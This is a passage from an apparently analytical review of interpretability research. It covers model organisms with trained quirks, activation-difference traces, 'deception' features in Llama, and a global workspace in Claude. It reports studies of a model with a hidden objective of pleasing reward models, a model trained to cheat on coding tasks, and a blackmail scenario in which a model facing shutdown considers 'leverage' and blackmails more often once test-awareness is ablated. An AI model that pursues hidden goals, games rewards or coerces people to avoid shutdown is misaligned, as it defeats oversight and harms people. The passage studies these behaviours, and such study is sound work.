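Drawing up the list is a large part of the work, though. There are about 10^106 ways to choose 51 features from the 2,408 active ones in Pythia-160M, too many to test. Testing features one at a time may not help, because the rest of the network can often compensate for the loss of one. Stecher and colleagues report that no single-feature test had found the group, and their own single-feature tests showed no significant difference between levels of the hierarchy. In Pythia-410M, removing the carriers did far more damage than removing short-lived roots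 from the same layers, so comparing checkpoints had revealed a difference that the hierarchy alone had not.

Their single-feature test is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. According to the appendix, the team sorted the carriers into three levels and compared those levels with one another. This comparison can't show whether carriers would have stood out from other features. The test also measured damage per firing. If two features do equal damage each time they are missing, but one fires five times as often, removing that one will do about five times as much damage overall. In the larger model, roots typically fire about five times as often as leaves, and anyone can measure that difference without a checkpoint.

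A fairer test of what history adds would choose about 50 features using only the finished model, such as those that fire most often or do the most total damage when removed one at a time. If removing them together did as much damage as removing the carriers, researchers could have found an equally important group without looking at the training record. If it did much less, researchers would have found something through the record that these simpler searches miss.

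History has a clearer advantage during training, because the finished weights aren't available to ablate yet. Someone monitoring a model at step 1,000 could use earlier training runs to decide which features to watch. With a classifier like Stecher and colleagues', they would have to watch about 370 features to catch 17 of the 37 future carriers.

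## Models trained on purpose to have a known behaviour

Stecher and colleagues could see which features lasted through Pythia's training, but not which of those features' effects training had favoured. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by training a chosen behaviour into a model. They call the result a model organism, biologists' term for the mice and fruit flies they study in place of other animals. Most teams make one by fine-tuning a finished language model, or training it further on a small, specialised set of texts. One model organism gives bad baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F or using butter straight from the freezer. Others hide a word or recommend reckless investments.

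Because researchers know what they trained into these models, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites the blind auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model in the game had a hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Teams used sparse autoencoders and other techniques, and identified the aim by inspecting which features were active.

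In a game like this, the correct answer comes from the model's training history. A team succeeds if it names the trained aim, even if the features it inspected only accompany the behaviour and do not produce it.

Model organisms are probably the fairest test of historical function labels, because the trainers' aim is known. But the trainers can be certain only of the task and the data, not of which effect gradient descent reinforced in a particular component.

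### Reading the subject of fine-tuning from unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activity even on text about something else, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a model organism and the original model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, halfway through the layers, and averaged the result:

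δ_j = (1/N) Σ_s [h_j^tuned(s) − h_j^original(s)]

Here h_j(s) is a model's activation vector at token j of sample s, and N is 10,000. Averaging tends to cancel differences that depend on the particular text, leaving whatever fine-tuning added across all samples.

To interpret this average, the team used a method called Patchscope to find words associated with it. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled-up copy of the average to its activity as it generated text. For a model trained to express a love of cats, Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

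They tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 received the activation difference results for each organism, could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, and then described the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model that knew the answer graded the description from 1 to 5. GPT-5 got at least the broad subject right (a grade of 2 or higher) for 91% of the organisms and earned a 4 or 5 for 30%. Without the activation differences, it reached those grades for only 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts.

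For the models with false beliefs, a grade of 2 required identifying only the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required specific false facts. The topic is evidently easier to identify from the trace than what the model learned about it.

The cat model was fine-tuned only on number sequences, so someone reading the data wouldn't have guessed that it would learn a preference for cats. The activation difference was more informative about the outcome of training than the data was, which makes this model an exception to the idea that the trace simply reflects the training text.

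The method also uses the model's history, because the original model is an earlier checkpoint. Szablewski and colleagues found that their own methods generally needed such a comparison to get the strongest results, and they point out that many real-world models have no natural counterpart to compare with. But the checkpoint doesn't have to come from immediately before the fine-tuning. For five sets of false facts on two models, Minder and colleagues got similar grades when they compared the model organism with a version from before its training as a chatbot. Ordinary chatbot training left little or no detectable trace, which suggests that model organisms are easier to interpret than most models.

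### Whether the trace has a function

The activation difference could be only a mark of what happened, like the scratches a chisel leaves on wood, or it could do something for the model. To find out, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along the trace with the corresponding part of the original model's activity:

h_new = h_tuned + P(h_original − h_tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

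The matrix P picks out the part of the activity in the direction δ and leaves the rest unchanged. The team then measured how the replacement changed the loss, averaging over three sets of false facts.

Removing the trace clearly raised the loss on the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested. A control, which made the same replacement along directions taken from differences in ordinary activity, had much less effect. On ordinary web text, removing the trace reduced the loss in the Qwen and Llama models. In the Gemma model it raised the loss slightly, but so did the control.

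The trace is therefore more than a mark, because it helps the model predict the fine-tuning texts. Minder and colleagues suspect that it is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always predicting cakes. The fine-tuning data contains no jokes about baristas, so training does not penalize the model for predicting cakes in one. On this account, the trace has a selected-effect function, though the evidence comes from the finished model and not from measurements taken during fine-tuning.

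However, expecting text about cakes is a different function from producing the false beliefs that the trainers wanted, because it would help a model predict correct baking advice just as well as bad advice. Researchers can't tell from a rise in the loss on the fine-tuning texts whether the trace makes the model recommend 450°F. They would have to remove the trace and ask the model how hot the oven should be.

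A second experiment provides some indirect evidence. The team kept 40,000 fine-tuning texts and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary web text. One web text for every ten fine-tuning texts substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts, GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above 2. A plausible reason is that a model also trained on other subjects does better if it predicts cakes only when the text is about baking.

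In the Llama model, the false beliefs weakened along with the trace. In the Qwen and Gemma models they weakened much less, so these models apparently didn't need a strong trace to learn the false facts. But the models trained without web text might still use their traces. Leavitt and Morcos's penalty similarly didn't show whether ordinary networks use their selective neurons.

### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

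If researchers could tell what to look for inside a model from what it was trained to do, two models trained to show the same behaviour equally often should look fairly similar to them. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 model organisms based on the roughly one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each had one of three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

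The team used three kinds of training data:

- Example conversations in which the assistant shows the quirk.
- Documents that convey the quirk indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements.
- Preference pairs, which are two answers to the same question, with training making the answer that shows the quirk likelier relative to the other.

They fine-tuned models on each kind of data, both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated material, which gives six methods. For the seventh, they added preference pairs to the data from OLMo's original training, with the pairs making up less than 2.5% of the total. This method was meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident.

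A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to diagnose, so the team adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The table gives the results for five OLMo models that mention submarines. The logit lens is a method that turns activity inside a model into probabilities for words. The last column shows how much probability it gave to words related to the quirk when applied to the activation difference in the last layer.

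| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs in the original training | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, mixed | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, alone | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The models behave similarly, but the quirk is about 20 times as visible in the last model as in the first. (The table omits models trained on documents because their ordinary answers gave the quirk away.)

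The ranking changed with the layer, the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. One layer earlier, the same interpretability method gave the opposite ranking, with 0.10 for preference pairs alone and 0.003 for conversations alone. This makes it hard to explain the original ranking by what each training method reinforces. Example conversations reward making all military talk more likely. That change would do little to lower the loss on preference pairs, because the two answers in a pair differ only in whether they mention submarines.

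Training the quirk in as part of the original preference training made it harder to find in most tests. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order usually made little difference, so the variation between methods is probably not just noise.

Szablewski and colleagues also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words. The oracles received activity only from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and another language model guessed the quirk from their descriptions. The guesses were correct 41.1% of the time for the trained model organisms. The team then trained 96 more models on the answers of model organisms built on the other base model. These students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the guesses were correct only 16.3% of the time for them, and 5.6% of the time for students whose teachers had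 learned from preference pairs.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that model organisms may be easy to interpret partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model trained on its teacher's ordinary answers wouldn't pick up that style. If they are right, some of what interpretability methods detect in model organisms comes from the artificial training data and has little to do with how the model produces the quirk.

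Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk much harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' results, but the two teams held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning texts the same, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training until the quirk was equally strong. For the cake quirk, the OLMo model trained on mixed preference data was given about 6,750 examples of the quirk, compared with about 2,700 for the one trained on preference pairs alone. The extra examples may not fully explain the conflict, because the teams also read the models' activity in different ways.

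Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in the auditing game, were of little use here. On general prompts, they revealed a quirk above the level of noise in only one of 12 Gemma models. They did better on military prompts that didn't mention submarines, where all five of the submarine models tested stood out. But an auditor would have to suspect that the quirk concerned the military before trying such prompts. The team used one ready-made autoencoder on a single layer of a small model, so the results don't show how well the technique works in general.

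All five models in the table were trained to mention submarines, but knowing this about a model isn't enough to predict how visible its quirk will be. The results also don't show that the models use different mechanisms to mention submarines, since they could share one mechanism and differ in what else fine-tuning changed.

### Testing whether a component produces the behaviour

Suppose researchers train a model to mention submarines, compare it with the original, and find a direction in its activity that the logit lens associates with submarines. Even if that reading is correct, it doesn't show that the direction produces the mentions. The direction might make naval language more likely in general without causing the quirk, or it might become active because another component has already made a mention of submarines likely.

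Barez and colleagues urge similar caution about probing classifiers, which researchers use to test whether a layer's activity contains particular information, such as a word's part of speech. Finding the information does not show what the network does with it.

Steering is better evidence, but the form Minder and colleagues used wouldn't be conclusive. They added the direction at every token, as strongly as they could while keeping the text coherent. The result shows what the direction can do when amplified, but its effect at normal strength could be much smaller or different.

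A more direct test would combine their replacement method with Szablewski and colleagues' measure of behaviour:

1. Ask the fine-tuned model a set of military questions and count how often it mentions submarines.
2. Ask them again while replacing its activity along the direction with the original model's activity, and count again.
3. Repeat the replacement along control directions, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect.
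4. Check that the model still recognises the questions as military and answers them sensibly. A model that no longer recognised them would also stop mentioning submarines.

The researchers could then calculate how much of the trained behaviour disappeared:

share removed = (r_tuned − r_replaced) / (r_tuned − r_original)

where each r is the proportion of answers that mention submarines. The original OLMo model mentions them in 20.7% of its answers, and the model trained on conversations alone does so in 75.2%. If the replacement brought this down to 30%, it would have removed 45.2/54.5, or 83%, of what fine-tuning added, and the researchers would have good reason to say that the direction helps produce the quirk. If the rate fell only to 70%, the share would be about 10%. With 435 questions, the number Szablewski and colleagues used, a fall that small could easily be due to chance, though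 comparing the answers question by question would be more sensitive.

A small share wouldn't prove that the direction plays no part, because other components might compensate. Researchers could also add the direction to the original model at its normal strength. If the original model then mentioned submarines in military answers but not elsewhere, the direction would be enough to produce the quirk without the other changes from fine-tuning. If it mentioned them everywhere, the direction would explain the submarines, but something else would have to restrict them to military subjects.

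In all of these tests, researchers know from the training history which behaviour to measure, and they have the original model for comparison. Someone investigating a supposed deception feature in an ordinary model may have neither.

The same tests would work on a model not trained to have the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues instructed the original OLMo model to mention submarines, and it did so about as often as a fine-tuned one. If replacing activity along the same direction stopped the mentions in both models, the causal-role label "helps produce mentions of submarines" would be accurate for both. But training on submarines could explain that role only in the fine-tuned model.

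## Deception features and the global workspace as claims about cognition

In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe the mental abilities the programmer hopes they will have. He wrote that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead other people and especially himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understands anything.

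A sparse autoencoder only numbers the features it finds in a language model, as in G0034. Labels that use mental terms come later, often from another language model that has read a few examples. "Deception feature" is such a label, and it can mean anything from "fires on stories about swindlers" to "shows that the model is lying".

### From firing to deceiving

The claims that a researcher might make with the label "deception" are listed here roughly from least to most demanding:

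| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on text about deceit | It fires on new passages about deceit, and seldom on passages that are similar in other ways |
| It influences what the model writes about deceit | Amplifying or suppressing it changes such writing, and doing the same to unrelated features doesn't |
| It is active when the model itself says what is false | It fires when the model contradicts something it has correctly represented, even if the text never mentions deceit |
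| The model is deceiving someone | The model says the false thing because of what the listener will then believe, and the feature helps to bring this about |

The subject of a text is weak evidence of its writer's honesty. A feature that tracks deceit as a theme should fire when a model accurately summarises a fraud trial, while one that tracks the model's own falsehoods should fire when the model tells a programmer that a failing test has passed. Researchers who look only at top-activating examples will probably never see cases like the false test report.

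A model may also state a falsehood by mistake, so researchers need separate evidence that it has the right answer, such as its giving that answer when the question is rephrased. Or it may be playing a villain at a user's request, in which case it deceives nobody. To find evidence of an aim to deceive, researchers could vary what the listener already knows. A model that misreports a test result only to people who can't check it behaves much more like a deceiver than one that misreports it to everybody.

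Researchers have not settled whether any model has such aims. Williams and colleagues ask whether the most advanced models have the cognitive states that lying and deceiving require, and how to identify those states. They treat this as a problem for philosophers as well as engineers because it depends partly on what deception is.

### Suppressing deception features in Llama

The conclusion of one prominent experiment depends heavily on what "deception" means. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven commercial chatbots to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back in as input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Five chatbots described an experience in all 50 trials, and the other two did so in 66% and 96%. After control prompts, such as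 one about writing a history of the Roman Empire, six of the seven almost never did. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, often described an experience without being told to focus on anything.

These descriptions could be role-play. Berg and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, for which the company Goodfire provides labeled sparse autoencoder features. They chose features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-focus prompt, they asked Llama, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?", and told it to answer honestly, while steering it by amplifying or suppressing these features.

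Each trial in the main test suppressed or amplified two to four of the features, picked at random, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. Llama generated claims of being conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of the 50 with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues reason that if the model were role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, increasing deception and role-play should have produced more of these claims. Instead, it produced fewer. They say this result, "taken at face value", implies that models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences.

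With neutral names, as McDermott recommends, the finding is that subtracting features F1 to F6 makes Llama say yes and adding them makes it say no. This effect is still large and surprising, but it doesn't show which answer is sincere. Showing that would require evidence that the features are active in the model's own insincere statements and help cause them, which the experiment didn't test.

Another reading is that the features track deceit and pretence as themes. Amplifying them would then push Llama towards writing about pretence, which it could easily do in an answer about its own consciousness by describing its awareness as pretended. Some of the amplified answers fit this reading. In one, Llama calls itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it calls its words "a fabrication of awareness". One of the features also has a label about concealing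 an artificial nature, so amplifying it might make the model more likely to mention being artificial.

Berg and colleagues tested whether the features affect honesty more generally by running the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Llama answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and suppression did better in 28 of 29 categories. These results show that the effect isn't confined to talk about consciousness.

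However, someone who repeats a common misconception is usually mistaken rather than dishonest. The language model that graded the answers had to mark each one "truthful" or "deceptive", with no option for an honest mistake. The result therefore shows that steering changes accuracy. Both averages also come from steered models, so they don't show how much suppression helped and how much amplification hurt. A model steered towards trickery might well write more falsehoods even if the features have nothing to do with its honesty in normal use.

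### Objections and replies

Developers train chatbots to deny being conscious, so suppressing the deception features might just weaken that training. Berg and colleagues reply that suppression would then have loosened other restrictions too. They tried the same steering on requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, with 20 trials for each, and suppression produced no surge of forbidden material. Amplification raised the average toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale, and political bias went from 1.35 under suppression to 1.90 under amplification, but they don't regard this as a systematic effect. They accept that suppression may still partly undo the trained denials, and that settling the question would require testing base models, which haven't had this later training.

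Their other reply is that steering changed Llama's reports only after the self-focus prompt. After the control prompts, Llama never reported an experience, whether the features were suppressed or amplified. But this result is a problem for the idea that the denials are role-play. If suppressing the features makes Llama honest, then Llama was honest when it reported no experience after the control prompts with the features suppressed. Berg and colleagues could say that Llama has experiences only while it is focusing on itself. Its ordinary denials would then be true, so they couldn't also be evidence of role-play.

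Berg and colleagues themselves raise what may be the hardest objection, that a model could imitate the many descriptions of inner life in human writing without representing the imitation as role-play. Role-play features would then not fire, so suppressing them wouldn't reduce the model's claims about its inner life. The researchers call the evidence insufficient to establish that current models are conscious.

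The reported controls vary the prompt or the topic, but not the features. Steering Llama just as strongly with features for humour or legal advice would show whether the effect has anything to do with deceit. If several unrelated sets of features also moved the answers from 96% to 16%, the deception label would not explain the effect.

### What the training data suggests about the label

Like other language models, Llama first learned to predict text written by people, including novels about swindlers, reports of fraud trials and advice on avoiding scams. Detecting that someone is lying helps the model predict such text, because liars say different things from honest people and others react to them differently. Training reinforced a feature that formed this way because it helped predict text about deceit. Before its training as a chatbot, Llama had no conversations of its own in which to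 lie, so training could not have reinforced the feature for marking the model's own lies.

Training history therefore supports a more modest name, such as "text about deceit" or "a speaker here is lying". This inference is based on the task and the data, not on a record of how these particular features affected the loss, so it is only a reasonable starting assumption. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who reads the label as a fact about Llama's sincerity.

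The modest name, "a speaker here is lying", could also be wrong. Developers later trained Llama to speak as an assistant, and the feature might have come to apply when the assistant is speaking. Some induction heads in Pythia first learned to copy and later came to represent tasks, so their early history would also have been a poor guide to their later function. Testing the feature on the fraud-trial summary and the false report about a test would show which use it has now.

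### A workspace in Claude

The label "global workspace", which comes from a theory of the human mind, implies a broader claim about how a model organises its processing. Many specialised processes in the brain, such as those for recognising faces or keeping our balance, run side by side without our awareness. According to the theory, we become conscious of something when the brain selects and broadcasts it to many of these processes at once, so that we can talk about it, reason with it and act on it.

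In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for activity that a model is disposed to put into words, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activity h at token t would alter the final layer's activity at that token and every later token t′, and averaged over 1,000 texts:

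J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read the activity at some layer, they multiply it by this matrix and convert the result into probabilities for words, as the model itself does at its last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the model's table for turning activity into word scores. The output is a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the model's activity. The researchers' J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

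They then tested five properties that theorists associate with conscious access. These are results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Property | Example | Wider result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model has picked soccer; after a swap for rugby in the J-space, it names rugby | Swapping a concept's J-space part put the new one in the top five answers in 59% of trials; swapping the rest did so in 5% |
| Control | Told to think of citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, the model has "orange" in its J-space | Concepts almost never appeared without an instruction |
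| Reasoning | Asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model answers 6 instead of 8 after "spider" is swapped for "ant" | 70% of swaps changed the answer as predicted |
| Flexible use | One swap of France for China changes the capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | After a swap of Spanish for French, the model says a Spanish passage is in French, but still continues it in Spanish | The same pattern held across eight passages |

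As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the link with report is partly built into the method, because the lens finds directions that influence what the model says. But the method doesn't guarantee that a model will use the same directions for unspoken steps in its reasoning, or that the small J-space part of a concept will matter so much more to report than the remaining 93% or so.

The J-space also has some of the expected structure. It carries meaningful content only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Within that range, the next block of neurons amplifies its directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, as one would expect of a signal that many parts of the model read.

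All of this evidence concerns causal role, so a network with the same weights and a different history would give the same results on every test. Gurnee and colleagues did compare a chatbot with its base model, and found that the base model already had a J-space. They don't know when in training the J-space forms, but the label doesn't depend on that.

### Reading intentions from the J-space

Researchers have also interpreted words in the J-space as signs of mental states. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that reveal an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. Before it replies, "leverage" and "threatening" appear in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as the model considering coercion. Yet in 180 runs of such scenarios without intervention, the model never attempted blackmail. The word "leverage" may show only that the model understood the emails, since any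 attentive reader would think of it.

The J-space also contained "fake" and "fictional". When the team ablated the directions for these and related words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The ablation is much stronger evidence than the word list for a mental description of the model, namely that recognising the test had helped to restrain it.

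Training history casts doubt on another interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had taught to cheat on programming tasks, first by training it on documents about cheating and then by rewarding it for solving tasks in which cheating worked. When the model began to answer ordinary requests for code, words such as "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" filled its J-space. The team calls this a representation of deceptive intent. But the words were already present at the checkpoint after the document training, before the model was rewarded for cheating. They could have been an association learned from the documents rather than an intention. The rewards then strengthened the signal and may have given it a new role. Ablating the words in the finished model and counting how often it cheats would test this.

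Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of that kind on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained it to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted to ask for one. Even when nobody interrupted, the trained model was more honest about software bugs it had claimed to find but had made up, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had also become more common in its J-space. Ablating the directions for these words raised the score to 0.22, so the directions were producing most of the improvement, whatever one calls them. The same ablation had no effect on the original model.

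One of their experiments also bears on Llama's claims to be conscious. Ablating the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, but it also flattened Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the first result alone doesn't show that Claude had been reporting on something inside it. Berg and colleagues could run the same comparison by asking Llama, under steering, whether a character in a story is conscious.

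### What the word "workspace" adds

"J-space" is about as neutral a name as G0034, and none of the results in the table depend on the idea of a workspace. Calling it a workspace is still useful because the term belongs to a theory that makes further predictions. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, described some of these predictions in an invited response published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the brain, a stimulus either enters the workspace or doesn't, and entry comes with a sudden jump in activity that they call ignition. An early draft of the work on Claude hadn't shown anything like ignition.

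Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, where the J-space begins to carry content, the activity switched sharply from one country to the other. Describing the J-space only as "directions the model can put into words" would have given little reason to try this experiment. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark but say that ignition has yet to be fully demonstrated.

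They also list ways the name doesn't fit. The brain keeps its workspace active by passing signals back and forth, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The theory predicts special neurons for the workspace, but Claude's J-space shares its units with everything else. About 25 directions are active at once, though many are facets of the same idea, whereas people can usually hold three or four items in mind. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its past.

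The name "global workspace" implies a claim about consciousness to some readers but not to others. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something *is* having it in the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them. Readers who agree on every measurement can still reach different conclusions because they disagree about what a workspace would imply.

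The contrast between "flexible" and "automatic" processing risks being circular, a problem McDermott would have recognised. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model's automatic tasks could be defined as those it can do without the J-space, but then no experiment could show the J-space to be necessary for an automatic task. They admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. When they ablated it, the model still answered multiple-choice exam questions and judged whether sentences were grammatical, but it got worse at trivia questions, translation and summaries. Trivia doesn't seem more flexible than an exam, and the difference may have more to do with whether the model chooses an answer or produces one.

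Anthropic says in its summary for general readers that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space. The list of tasks is more informative. Someone deciding whether to trust a model for translation would learn from the list that ablation harms translation, but could easily miss this if they read only the summary.

### Guarding against the label

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for AI safety. They treat the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem. They also propose a common framework for judging claims about mechanisms on five dimensions and discuss how to validate what models report about themselves.

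Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with random directions and with the rest of each concept's representation, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of their findings on an open model for the invited commentary. Such checks help test claims about causal role, but they do less to justify the word "workspace", because a replication of the swaps would give the same result whether or not the name is right.

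Features that already have labels need more care, because a researcher may select them by label and then use the same label to explain the results. Berg and colleagues could guard against this by publishing the passages on which each feature fires and asking people who don't know what the experiment was about to name the features. If those people chose "stories about con artists", the 96% and 16% figures would be unchanged, but few readers would take them as evidence that Llama's denials are insincere.
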